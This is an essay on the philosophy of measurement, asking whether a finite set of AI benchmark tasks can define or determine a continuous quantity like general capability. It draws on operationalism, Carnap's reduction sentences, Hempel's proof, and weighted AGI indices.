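# Can benchmark tasks fix a continuous quantity such as general capability?

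## The question, and three things "fixed by tasks" can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and AI developers use benchmarks to compare their models. MATH, for example, holds 12,500 competition problems from several branches of mathematics. Suppose a language model gets 62.5% of them right, the developer publishes the score, and a leaderboard ranks the model by it. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case and argues that the score is, at best, close to the share of further problems from the same mix that the model would solve. Nobody can tell from the score whether the model has trouble with large numbers or with long chains of reasoning. Yet most readers take it as a measure of how good the model is at mathematics.

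People rarely stop at mathematics. They give a model a battery, a finite collection of tasks or benchmarks read together as a test of one thing, and then speak of the model's general capability. General capability is a construct, a property that people infer from behaviour rather than observe directly. So is alignment, which is roughly how closely a system's aims and conduct match what people want from it. In both cases, people observe a finite list of tasks passed or failed, but they speak of a quantity that comes in fine degrees and has no obvious top. The question is whether the list can fix the quantity.

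Discussing the US Army's intelligence tests in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) warned that people can easily mistake an intelligence test for a foot rule because its results are expressed in numbers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) similarly contrasts a ruler, which measures length directly, with an AI benchmark, which indirectly assesses an abstract construct that has no definite metric.

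Still, there are reasons to treat capability as a matter of degree. People compare models and talk about how fast they improve. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that places models on one open-ended scale, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as much over two years as over the two years before. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a different measure, perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text.

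Voudouris and colleagues also offer a philosophical reason. They class capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and some glasses are more fragile than others even if nobody ever strikes them. Similarly, one model can be better at mathematics than another even if the two have never faced the same problems. The account also covers propensities, meaning what a system tends to do under given incentives, as opposed to what it is able to do. A model that gives out bomb-making instructions only under heavy pressure has a weaker propensity to do so than one that gives them out when asked politely. This is the natural way to make alignment a matter of degree, but the account does not explain how to get from many separate propensities to a single amount of alignment.

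### What kind of number a score is

A magnitude is a value of a property that comes in degrees, such as a length of five metres. A property is continuous if its values can lie arbitrarily close together, and unbounded if it has no highest value. Length is both, while the fullness of a glass is continuous but has a maximum. The number of eggs in a box of twelve is neither continuous nor unbounded. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, treats unbounded, continuous quantity as the paradigm of what physicists measure, and people who speak of general capability without a ceiling are treating it as the same kind of quantity.

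A MATH score is a count, like a number of eggs. With 12,500 problems there are 12,501 possible totals, and the highest is 100%. Averaging over many runs would fill in some of the values between these totals, but the maximum would still be 100%. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, shows how a test can reach its limit before the ability it measures does. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 later reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. Models could apparently still become more knowledgeable, even though their scores had little room left to rise.

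Scales also differ in how much information their numbers give. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales this way in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), and three of his types matter for benchmarks. An ordinal scale gives only order. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals, where squaring every number would lose no information because the order would stay the same. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature or calendar dates, has equal units but an arbitrary zero. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, but an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

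The same score can belong to different types of scale, depending on what it is taken to measure. As a count of right answers, 62.5% is on a ratio scale, since a model with that score solved twice as many problems as a model with 31.25%. It does not follow that the model has twice the mathematical ability, and even the claim that it has more needs an argument. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though intended to become interval scales. Epoch AI's comparison of growth rates needs at least an interval scale, because it compares differences between scores at different points on the scale.

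### Define, determine, or give evidence

Someone who says that the tasks *fix* a model's mathematical ability could be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

The boldest meaning is that the tasks define the quantity. On this view, mathematical ability just is the proportion of MATH problems that a model gets right. The 62.5% is then the ability itself rather than an estimate of it, and it can be wrong only through a clerical error or a scoring bug. Asking whether MATH is a good test of mathematical ability makes no sense. The ability also has the same structure as the score, including the ceiling at 100%.

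Someone could claim instead that the tasks determine the value of a quantity that exists apart from them. The temperature of a cup of tea is distinct from the height of a mercury column, but if the thermometer is properly calibrated, the height leaves only one temperature possible, within the instrument's error. For the 62.5% score to determine ability in this way, there must be a rule leading from score to ability, and no two models with the same score can differ in ability. But suppose two models both score 62.5%, and one fails nearly all the geometry while the other fails whenever a calculation runs long. Few people would insist that their mathematical ability must be equal. A defender can use the full pattern of passes and failures instead of the total, which does separate the two models, but then needs a rule that turns patterns into amounts. A definition would supply that rule, but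 without one somebody has to discover it.

The modest claim is that the tasks are evidence for the value. The 62.5% score makes some levels of ability more probable than others, and later findings may overturn the estimate. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes an instrument's reading from a measurement outcome. A reading describes the final state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object being measured, usually with an uncertainty attached, such as that it has a mass of 20 grams, give or take one, with a probability of 68%. On the evidential view, 62.5% is a reading, and inferring an outcome from it requires assumptions about the test and the model.

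*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) calls the main assumption transferability, meaning that performance on the benchmark justifies a conclusion about the broader capability. This assumption can fail if a model has met very similar problems in training, because the score then reflects preparation for that particular test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows two further warnings from research on human testing. A test may leave out part of the construct, or something outside the construct may raise or lower the scores. These are problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. They arise only if the construct is something more than the test.

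Voudouris and colleagues illustrate how far evidence can fall short of determining a quantity. In their example, you want to measure the temperature of some tea before anyone has a theory of thermal expansion. You gather eight indicators: some glass tubes of unknown liquids with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate, your hand, and a friend's hand. You dip each one in the tea and note whether the liquid passed its mark, the chocolate melted, or the hand flinched. Five of the eight respond, so you record the temperature as 62.5%. This figure is some evidence of temperature, since hotter tea sets off more of the indicators. But a different set of indicators would have produced a different figure for the same tea, and nothing in the procedure connects the tally to degrees.

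### The test as the definition

Of the three claims, the first has the simplest defence, and it came from a physicist with a practical problem. In the laboratory at Harvard, Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before, and at those pressures all the existing gauges broke down. What did "pressure" mean where no gauge worked? Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, answered for physical concepts generally: a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". Philosophers call the position operationalism. An operational definition equates a property with the result of a stated test procedure, so the length of a table is the number of times a measuring rod goes into it, laid end to end. (A weaker device, the reduction sentence, gives a term meaning only for things put under a stated test condition.)

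Psychology had a version of this four years earlier. Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." In context the line is fairly careful, though people often repeat it as a joke about psychologists. Boring called it a narrow definition and a starting point, to stand until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. The rest of the article already goes beyond that definition by discussing something behind the tests. Boring reports that the separate tests in a battery correlate only moderately with one another, and that psychologists explain this by supposing that each draws partly on a special ability and partly on a "common factor", intelligence. Adding up the scores is supposed to cancel out the special abilities.

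Boring also refused to apply the definition to animals without further evidence. He held that a rat's performance in a maze does not count as a test of intelligence until observed correlations connect the two. By that standard, a language model's score of 62.5% is not yet a measure of intelligence either. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. It argues that equating intelligence with what IQ tests test has served research on people well, partly because the scores correlate with things like academic achievement, but that this makes a poor universal definition, most clearly for non-human subjects.

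AI researchers still use operational definitions, often for good reason. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) sets aside the word "intelligence" because it has no agreed meaning, and defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". One advantage of this definition is that everyone knows what the resulting number refers to.

The standard objection is that every new test would then create a new concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the philosopher Carl Hempel raised it against Bridgman, complaining that concepts of length and temperature would multiply, unmanageably in practice and endlessly in theory. With benchmarks, this quickly becomes absurd, because scores change with the phrasing of the prompt and the format of the answer. If each procedure defines its own quantity, a model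 that scores 62.5% with one prompt and 59% with another has two different abilities, and we can't treat the scores as two estimates of the same ability. The problem is worst for general capability, because there would be nothing for it to be general across.

Bridgman foresaw this and accepted it. Carpenters measure length with rods, surveyors use beams of light, and astronomers can work out the distances to stars only through long chains of theory. Bridgman held that, strictly, these are different concepts and should have different names. Physicists may use the one word "length" for convenience as long as the methods give the same numbers wherever both apply. The places where one method takes over from another are "joints", and physicists who forget about them get nasty surprises. Bridgman thought Einstein's revolution was one such surprise, because physicists had extended the idea of simultaneity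 from nearby events to distant ones without asking how anybody would check it. So the operationalist's reply to Hempel is that multiplying concepts is caution rather than a defect. Perhaps all the methods do measure a single thing, but somebody has to show that they do.

This is excellent advice, and people who compile capability rankings should follow it more often. But it runs into trouble as a theory of what the words mean, because if the test is all there is to the quantity, it is hard to see why agreement between two tests should matter. The potter Josiah Wedgwood faced this problem in the 18th century. His kilns were too hot for mercury thermometers, so he built a new scale based on the shrinkage of small pieces of clay. He later converted it to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which could be measured over a range that overlapped with both the mercury and clay scales. One furnace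 came out at 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that Wedgwood's results put the melting point of silver far above red heat, when anyone who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. If the shrinkage of clay had defined high temperature, Daniell would have had no grounds to object. His objection was a good one because people already knew a great deal about heat that did not come from any thermometer. Michell draws the general conclusion for realists about measurement that a procedure for finding something out cannot also constitute what it finds.

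Benchmarks as they stand do not meet even Bridgman's minimum, which requires two methods to give the same number where both apply. If a model scores 62.5% on MATH and 90% on MMLU, the two numbers neither agree nor disagree, because they count different things. To check for agreement, someone first has to build a scale that both tests share, as Wedgwood did with the silver, and the assumptions behind that scale come from neither test.

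## Why no finite set of observations can define every value of a continuous quantity

Operational definitions also have a logical fault, which affects even a single well-made test. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, wanted every scientific term to have a traceable link to observation, and had once hoped that all the links could be definitions. He gave up that hope in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), using the word "soluble" to show the problem. Suppose we define a thing as soluble in water if and only if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. A wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever being put in water was not soluble, because wood doesn't dissolve. But in standard logic, an if-then statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, and for the match the "if" part was never true. The definition therefore makes the match soluble,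 along with anything else that is never put in water.

Any definition of the form "x has Q if and only if, when tested, x responds" is also met by everything that is never tested. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, gives an example from psychology. According to Edward Tolman and two colleagues, to say that a rat expects food at a certain place is to say that if it is hungry and finds its usual path blocked, it will run down the path that points towards the place. Taken as a definition of this form, their explanation implies that every rat outside the maze expects food there, though Hempel notes that Tolman's next sentence shows he meant something more careful. A similar definition for a benchmark would be that a thing is good at mathematics if and only if it scores at least 60% when someone runs MATH on it. Thermostats would meet this definition, because nobody has run MATH on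 one.

The natural reply is that a soluble thing *would* dissolve if someone put it in water, and the match would not have. Voudouris and colleagues use the same kind of "would" for the wine glass on the shelf. Hempel considered building causal necessity into the "if", but set the idea aside because nobody had made it clear enough. That worry may not trouble everyone today. But "would" is still a problem for anyone who wants the observed tasks to define an ability, because it brings in results that nobody has observed, such as a model's score on a test it never took.

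Carnap's own repair was to put the test condition first: if someone puts a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. With C for the test condition, E for the response and Q for the property, the faulty definition was Q ↔ (C → E), and the repaired sentence is C → (Q ↔ E). Carnap called this a bilateral reduction sentence. It is true of the match whether or not the match is soluble, so it no longer falsely implies that the match is soluble, but it doesn't imply that the match is insoluble either. So far, "soluble" has a meaning only for things that someone puts in water.

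The gap can be closed by a definition that covers untested cases. Defining Q as "tested and responded" means that everything untested lacks Q, while defining it as "untested, or responded" means that everything untested has it. Carnap rejected both definitions because scientists want to leave untested cases open until they learn more. They can then decide some of these cases by adding laws. For example, if two things made of the same substance are always either both soluble or both insoluble, then experiments on other pieces of wood show whether the match is soluble.

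An AI developer relies on a law of this sort when it tests one copy of a model and publishes the score for all of them. Carnap acknowledged that people discover such laws hold in the cases they can test, then decide to use the word so that the laws hold in the other cases too. This decision is easy for identical copies of a model, but harder when the same model has a different system prompt or new tools.

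### Two tests for one ability

Few scientific terms depend on a single test. Carnap's example is the strength of an electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat in the wire, the swing of a magnetic needle, or the amount of silver or hydrogen that the current separates out of a liquid. Each method gets its own reduction sentence. Terms that already have a meaning can then help introduce further terms, forming a reduction chain, a series of such sentences that leads from a theoretical term down to observable results. For example, someone might introduce "general capability" through mathematical ability, coding ability and so on, and introduce each of those through benchmark scores. Lutz (2014), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, judges the requirement that a term have such a chain almost trivial as a criterion for whether the term has empirical meaning.

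What interested Hempel was that a chain with two tests on it is no longer just a stipulation about words. Suppose there are two tests of whether a model can do long division. The digits test has twenty sums typed out in numerals, and the story test has twenty sums dressed up as stories about sharing apples. The pass mark on both is eighteen. Here are the two reduction sentences:

- If a model takes the digits test, it can do long division if and only if it passes.
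- If a model takes the story test, it can do long division if and only if it passes.

Together, the two sentences imply that any model that passes the digits test will also pass the story test if it takes it, because passing the digits test means the model can do long division, and a model that can do long division must pass the story test. Similar steps show that a model that fails either test will fail the other. In symbols, C₁ → (Q ↔ E₁) and C₂ → (Q ↔ E₂) together imply (C₁ and E₁) → (C₂ → E₂). This conclusion no longer includes the ability Q. It is a prediction about test results, and it could easily be false.

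For electric current, the corresponding prediction is true, because a given swing of the needle goes with a given amount of silver. But if a model passes the digits test and fails the story test, the two sentences imply that it both can and cannot do long division. The results don't determine whether the tester should drop the story test because it measures reading, speak of two abilities, as Bridgman would have, or suspect that something went wrong during testing.

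This problem gets worse as more tests are added. If fifty tests all introduce the same yes-or-no ability, a model that takes them all must either pass them all or fail them all. Only two of the more than one quadrillion conceivable patterns of results are then possible. If every MATH problem tested the same yes-or-no ability in this sense, a score of 62.5% would be impossible.

A more sensible approach is to treat the ability as a matter of degree and give each task its own threshold. If a model attempts a task, its ability meets that task's threshold if and only if it solves the task. With *n* tasks and *n* different thresholds, this permits *n* + 1 patterns, in which the model solves nothing, only the easiest task, the easiest two, and so on up to all *n*. But a model that solves a harder task and misses an easier one still produces a contradiction. Somebody also has to supply the thresholds,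 since a list of passes and failures doesn't include them.

Even one test can produce a contradiction if people run it more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* shows that Carnap's own sentence about solubility implies that something that dissolves in water once will dissolve in water every time, because the sentence covers every time at which a thing goes into water. Carnap's claim that a single bilateral reduction sentence asserts no facts is therefore not quite right. Sugar can be expected to dissolve every time, but language models often generate words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next.

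Carnap later allowed rules that hold only with a certain probability, such as 0.8, and considered them especially important in psychology. Such a rule removes the contradiction, because a model with the ability may sometimes fail. But a failure no longer proves that the ability is absent.

### Leaving the meaning open

Carnap had a practical reason for preferring reduction sentences to definitions. A definition settles the meaning of a term once and for all, so if scientists later invent a test that applies where the old one didn't, they have to replace the definition with one that conflicts with it. With reduction sentences, they can keep the old sentence and add another for the new test.

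Hempel illustrates this with the mercury thermometer while discussing an argument by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Suppose that at some stage physicists interpret "temperature" only through mercury thermometer readings. If those readings give only part of the meaning, physicists can add thermometers with other fillings for temperatures below mercury's freezing point or above its boiling point. Laws about temperature, such as those connecting a metal rod's temperature with its length or electrical resistance, then apply over a much wider range. But if the mercury readings are the whole meaning, temperature is undefined outside mercury's range until physicists give up the definition.

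Intelligence is Hempel's other example. Many intelligence tests require reading, or at least extensive use of language. If such a test fully defines intelligence, psychologists will have difficulty applying the concept to very young children or animals. A battery of typed questions and answers has the same limitation when someone wants to compare a chatbot with a program that steers a robot arm. If the battery is a complete definition of intelligence, it must either exclude the robot-arm program or be changed, whereas if it is only a partial criterion, it leaves that program's intelligence undetermined.

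Hempel did not think this refuted the defenders of definition. Scientists can change their definitions, and whether doing so expands the old theory or creates a new one is largely a question of terminology. He found the example more useful for describing what scientists intend. When they introduce something like a magnetic field, they think of it as existing apart from its observable symptoms and expect to find more symptoms later.

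People who build benchmarks seem to think in much the same way. When models reach the top of one test, developers bring in a harder one and keep talking about the same ability, which would make little sense if the old test defined it. *The Evaluation Trap* describes what happens when people accept performance on a benchmark as sufficient evidence of a capability. They optimise models for the benchmark's version of the capability, and the benchmark can't show what that version leaves out.

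### Why Carnap gave up on chains for theoretical terms

By 1956, Carnap had decided that reduction sentences suit simple dispositions but not the central terms of a theory, such as "mass". One negative result is enough to rule out a simple disposition. For example, a lump that is put in water and doesn't dissolve is not soluble. One negative result isn't decisive for theoretical terms, and Hempel reports two reasons Carnap gave for this.

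One reason is that each observational rule has a limited range. There is no direct rule for the mass of a body too small to see or too big to handle. Carnap (1966) notes that a physicist would call a weight of 93 pounds observable, because measuring it takes only a balance scale, but would not say the same about the mass of a molecule. The MATH benchmark also has a limited range, with a floor and a ceiling. A program that can't write a sentence scores zero, and so does a slightly better program that can write one.

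Carnap's other reason is that every rule has an unstated condition that nothing disturbs the test. A compass needle turns when a current flows in a nearby wire, but nobody should infer a current from the needle during a magnetic storm. With benchmarks, a length limit may cut off a correct answer, the grading program may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", or the model may have seen the problem in training. Testers can check for each of these, but they can't check for disturbances they haven't thought of, so no finite list of further observations can fully replace the condition "provided nothing interfered".

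These are good reasons to think that a benchmark score is not conclusive. Hempel pointed out, however, that they don't prove that theoretical terms can't be defined by observations. A property can have a clear observational definition even if no finite number of observations would settle whether a given thing has it.

Hempel's most familiar example defines a magnet as something that attracts every iron object in its vicinity. People can observe everything this definition mentions, but to establish that a particular bar is a magnet, they would have to show that it will attract any piece of iron ever brought near it, which is a claim about infinitely many cases. Similarly, a million correct sums would not establish that a model can correctly add any two whole numbers, since there are always larger numbers to try.

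Hempel also gives an example of the reverse case. Finding one heavier object proves that a rock is not the heaviest, but if there are infinitely many objects, no finite number of weighings can prove that the rock is the heaviest.

We might require a definition to state, in observational terms, exactly when a word applies. We might also require it to provide a finite criterion, meaning that some finite set of observations would prove that the word applies in a given case and some other finite set would prove that it doesn't. "Magnet" meets only the first requirement, while "solved at least 7,500 of these 12,500 problems on this run" meets both.

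### Hempel's proof

For quantities with infinitely many possible values, Hempel proved that the stronger demand is impossible to meet. The proof takes length as its example and is quite short:

1. Observers have a finite vocabulary for what they see. They can name some objects and describe their properties and relations.
2. Observers can also record amounts, such as weight in grams or age in days. But direct observation can distinguish only a finite number of different weights or ages.
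3. There is therefore only a finite number of different situations that observers can tell apart, though it may be enormous.
4. In theory, the distance between two points can have any non-negative value, so there are infinitely many possible distances.
5. A definition of the stronger kind would have to match each distance with its own finitely observable situation. Two distances cannot share one, because the same observations would then prove that the points were both distances apart.
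6. There are more distances than situations, so no such definition exists.

The proof applies to any quantity with infinitely many possible values, including one that rises in whole steps but has no highest value. People usually speak of general capability as both continuous and without an upper limit, so it is covered either way. The proof does not apply to a scale of five grades, so it does not rule out defining grade A as a score of at least 90% on a stated battery of tests.

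The proof applies to AI benchmarks because a benchmark has only finitely many possible results. A battery of *n* pass/fail tasks has 2ⁿ possible patterns of passes and failures, but only *n* + 1 possible totals. With ten tasks there are 1,024 patterns and 11 totals, and 252 of the patterns share the total of five. For MATH, the number of patterns is 3,763 digits long, but it is still finite, while a continuous quantity has infinitely many values between 0 and 1 alone.

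Partial credit can't define every value of a continuous quantity, because a marking scheme has a finite number of marks. Repeated runs can't either. A thousand runs of a model on one problem can produce only 1,001 different success rates. The model's underlying chance of success might be any number between 0 and 1, including irrational numbers such as 1/√2, which no success rate from a finite number of runs can equal. More runs will probably bring the success rate closer to the underlying chance, but the rate still only estimates that chance rather than defining it.

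Step 3 fixes the number of tasks in advance, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that limit. If testers can make a battery as long as they like, provided it is finite, there are infinitely many possible patterns, enough to give every whole number, or even every fraction, its own pattern. But all the finite patterns can go on one list, and Georg Cantor proved in the 19th century that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every real number between 0 and 1. So if capability is continuous in the way that physicists take length to be, with a value for every real number in some range, finite batteries can't define every value, however long they are.

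A finite set of tasks can still measure a quantity finely. If each task has a different known threshold, and a model solves the task exactly when the model's level reaches that threshold, then *n* tasks divide the scale into *n* + 1 intervals, and a model's results place it in one of them. A tester could make the intervals within a given stretch of the scale as narrow as needed by adding tasks there. But if the quantity has no maximum, the highest interval has no upper limit, and all models that solve every task fall in it together, however much they differ, until someone writes a harder task.

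### Length from a bar

Hempel also pointed out that the proof rules out only a finite criterion for each value. It still allows an observational definition for each value if the definition may use words like "every" and "there is" and the mathematics of infinite sets. Hempel showed how to construct such a definition for length.

Any segment that exactly coincides with a standard metre bar is defined as 100 centimetres long. A segment is a quarter as long if four segments that each match it, laid end to end, match the bar. The same method defines every fraction of the bar's length and every multiple of those fractions. For an irrational length, the definition uses an infinite sequence of points along the segment that approach its far end, each at a rational distance from the near end. The segment's length is the limit of these distances. Every possible length can therefore be defined using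 only the bar, points, segments, and the relations of matching and joining. But the definitions of irrational lengths don't provide finite criteria, because nobody can inspect an infinite sequence of points.

Hempel admitted that this definition has drawbacks. Some philosophers reject set theory as obscure and won't accept a definition that depends on it. The definition also treats points as visible marks, and there is no infinite sequence of marks between two marks on a real rod. Anyone who carries out the procedure will therefore always get a rational number. But in Euclidean geometry, a square with sides of 100 centimetres has a diagonal of 100√2 centimetres, which is irrational. So even this definition of length, strictly applied, fails to give physicists what they need. Hempel added that success with one quantity would not show that such definitions exist for all the others.

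Measuring capability the way we measure length would require counterparts to the bar, matching and joining. The bar's counterpart is easy to find, since developers could freeze one model and declare it the unit. That choice would be no more arbitrary than the choice of a metal bar.

Matching is harder to define for models than for rods. Two rods that match in length will still match whatever they are next used to measure, while two models with the same score on MATH may score differently on a test with more geometry. A stricter rule could require the models to agree on every problem, but then hardly any two different models would match, so the rule would be of little use for comparing capabilities.

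Joining looks even harder. Any two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but two copies of a model working together aren't twice as capable as one in any obvious sense. They may catch some of each other's mistakes, but if the model can't do geometry, two copies probably can't either.

It is more promising to join tasks. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of two problems, and its success on one doesn't affect its chance on the other. Its chance of solving both is then a quarter, and if the scale counts halvings of the chance, the difficulties add up: one halving for each problem, two for the pair. However, this gives an amount of difficulty to tasks for one particular model, and the assumption that the successes are independent may be false. (Measurement theorists have worked out what conditions relations like matching and joining must satisfy before they yield numbers,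 in results they call representation theorems.)

### Defining a quantity through its theory

In practice, physicists introduce their quantities together rather than one at a time from observations. *Two Constants in Carnap's View on Scientific Theories* (Lutz, 2020) quotes Hempel's earlier view that scientists set up a theory containing all of its terms, such as "mass" and "proton", and then connect the theory to experience. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel calls the connecting sentences an interpretative system. They are finite in number, consistent with the theory, and contain both theoretical and observational terms. They may have any logical form, including definitions and reduction sentences. The system doesn't have to give a separate test for each term, and for some terms it may imply observable conditions only in combination with others.

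One of Carnap's rules, which Lutz also quotes, connects temperature to observation only loosely. If one body feels warmer than another, its temperature is higher, but the converse doesn't hold because people can't feel small differences in temperature. A similar rule for models might be that one model is more capable than another if, on a wide range of fair tests, it solves everything the other solves and more. That rule is plausible, but it doesn't rank two models when each solves something the other misses.

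Carnap's 1956 paper appeared in *The Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis*, a volume from a research centre in Minnesota. Its editors, Feigl and Scriven (1956), report that the centre's staff agreed almost unanimously that theoretical concepts get their meaning from their place in a "nomological net", a network of laws. This view leads to a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains with gas thermometers. A gas thermometer works only if changes in temperature produce proportional changes in the volume of a gas. To check that law, physicists need to know temperatures, and to know temperatures they need that law or another like it. Joseph Sneed named this the problem of theoretical terms. Anyone who infers a model's capability from its scores also relies on an assumption about how capability produces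 scores, and nobody can check that assumption against capabilities measured without one.

An idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey avoids this problem. A physicist can claim that there is *some* quantity that obeys the laws of the theory and has the stated links to observation, rather than claiming that temperature does. This weaker claim has exactly the same observable consequences as the original theory.

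Carnap eventually used Ramsey's idea to construct the explicit definitions that had seemed impossible in 1936. He presented them in a 1959 lecture, using a logical device called the epsilon operator (Psillos 2000, *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*). The operator picks out one thing that fits a description, if anything does, without specifying which. Temperature is then, roughly, whatever the operator picks out from the things that fit the theory of heat. Carnap deliberately left the definition indeterminate so that physicists could add new laws and tests without withdrawing it.

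Someone could define general capability in the same way, as whatever quantity fits a theory of capability, and the definition would not have to change with each new benchmark. But it would be no better than the theory, and so far little theory of capability exists. Benchmarks are supposed to connect the theory's laws to observations, but a list of benchmarks does not supply those laws.

### Doing without the quantity

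Perhaps, then, people should drop the quantity and use only the scores. Hempel's title refers to an argument for doing this. If a theoretical term does its job, it helps scientists infer some observations from others, and they could replace it with a rule that connects the observations directly. If it doesn't do its job, they have no use for it. Either way, the term is unnecessary. The logician William Craig proved a theorem that supports the first half of the argument. Under very mild conditions, any theory with theoretical terms can be replaced by a system without them that has all the same consequences for observation. Dropping capability would mean predicting how AI models will do on new tasks directly from how they did on old ones.

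Hempel's discussion of floating objects suggests why people might not want to stop at rules about observable things, though that is a respectable position. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is such a rule, and it is wrong about some heavy woods and about hollow iron balls. The rule that a solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's gets these cases right, and it also covers all other solids and liquids. Specific gravity is just weight divided by volume, so the term is dispensable, but somebody still had to think of looking for one quantity behind the facts about wood and iron. Hempel saw this as a general advantage of theoretical terms, which encourage scientists to look for connections that nobody has yet observed.

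Length and mass also fail the finite test, and Hempel's proof uses length as its example. No ruler can distinguish every length from every other, and no balance can do so for masses, yet physicists assign values to both and state how uncertain those values are. Having only finitely many tasks therefore doesn't show that benchmarks can't measure general capability, because the same argument would rule out measuring length and mass. A critic of benchmarks needs to show, with evidence about models rather than a proof, that their results don't behave as they would if they depended on a single quantity.

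## Defining general capability outright: by a finite list of tests, or by all possible tasks

Hempel's proof still allows people to define general capability outright. They can equate it with the score on a fixed list of tests and accept a scale with a finite number of values. Or they can define it by reference to infinitely many tasks, much as Hempel's definition of length refers to infinitely many points. Researchers have tried both for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a person.

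A definition of general capability would help in judging claims that AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or named a test, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

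### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To turn this into a number, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities and give each one 10% of the total. A model that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

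| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

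This is only partly an operational definition. It fixes the ten abilities and their weights but not the questions. Testers can mark a model by hand, using whatever tests are best at the time, and different testers may arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having an ability. So they stipulate how the abilities add up to general intelligence, but the tests only give evidence about whether a model has each ability.

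In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still gave scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 only.

### How weights decide the ranking

The AGI score is a composite index, a weighted combination of scores that need not share one underlying cause. The testing company Artificial Analysis describes another in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Version 5.0 of its index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), but the weights within categories vary. A test with 91 office tasks counts for 15% of the index and one with 657 workflow tasks counts for 5%, so an average task in the first has more than twenty times the weight of one in the second.

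Weights matter because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take three tests:

| | Maths | Coding | Memory | Index with equal weights | Index with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 63 |

Model B is ahead if the tests count equally, and Model A is ahead if maths counts for half. The test results are the same either way, so they can't settle which model is more capable overall. Someone has to decide how much 30 extra points in maths are worth compared with 55 extra points in memory.

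Changing the weights can't always reverse a ranking. If one model does at least as well as another on every test, its weighted average can't be lower unless some weights are negative. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten of the AGI score's domains, so no set of non-negative weights puts GPT-4 ahead. But GPT-5's overall score of 57% does depend on the weights. It would be 100% if all the weight were on mathematics and 0% if all the weight were on memory storage.

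Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible choices and warn that the total could mislead, because a model could score 90% overall while being unable to store any new memories. They recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

The choice of what to list also introduces weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to sixteen broad abilities listed by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. McGrew's list also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while the AGI score counts them as two. If those two abilities shared one slot equally, and all nine slots had the same weight, GPT-5 would score 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological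 theory but keeps only five domains and gives half the total to sensorimotor ability. A chatbot with no body could presumably never score above 50% on that index.

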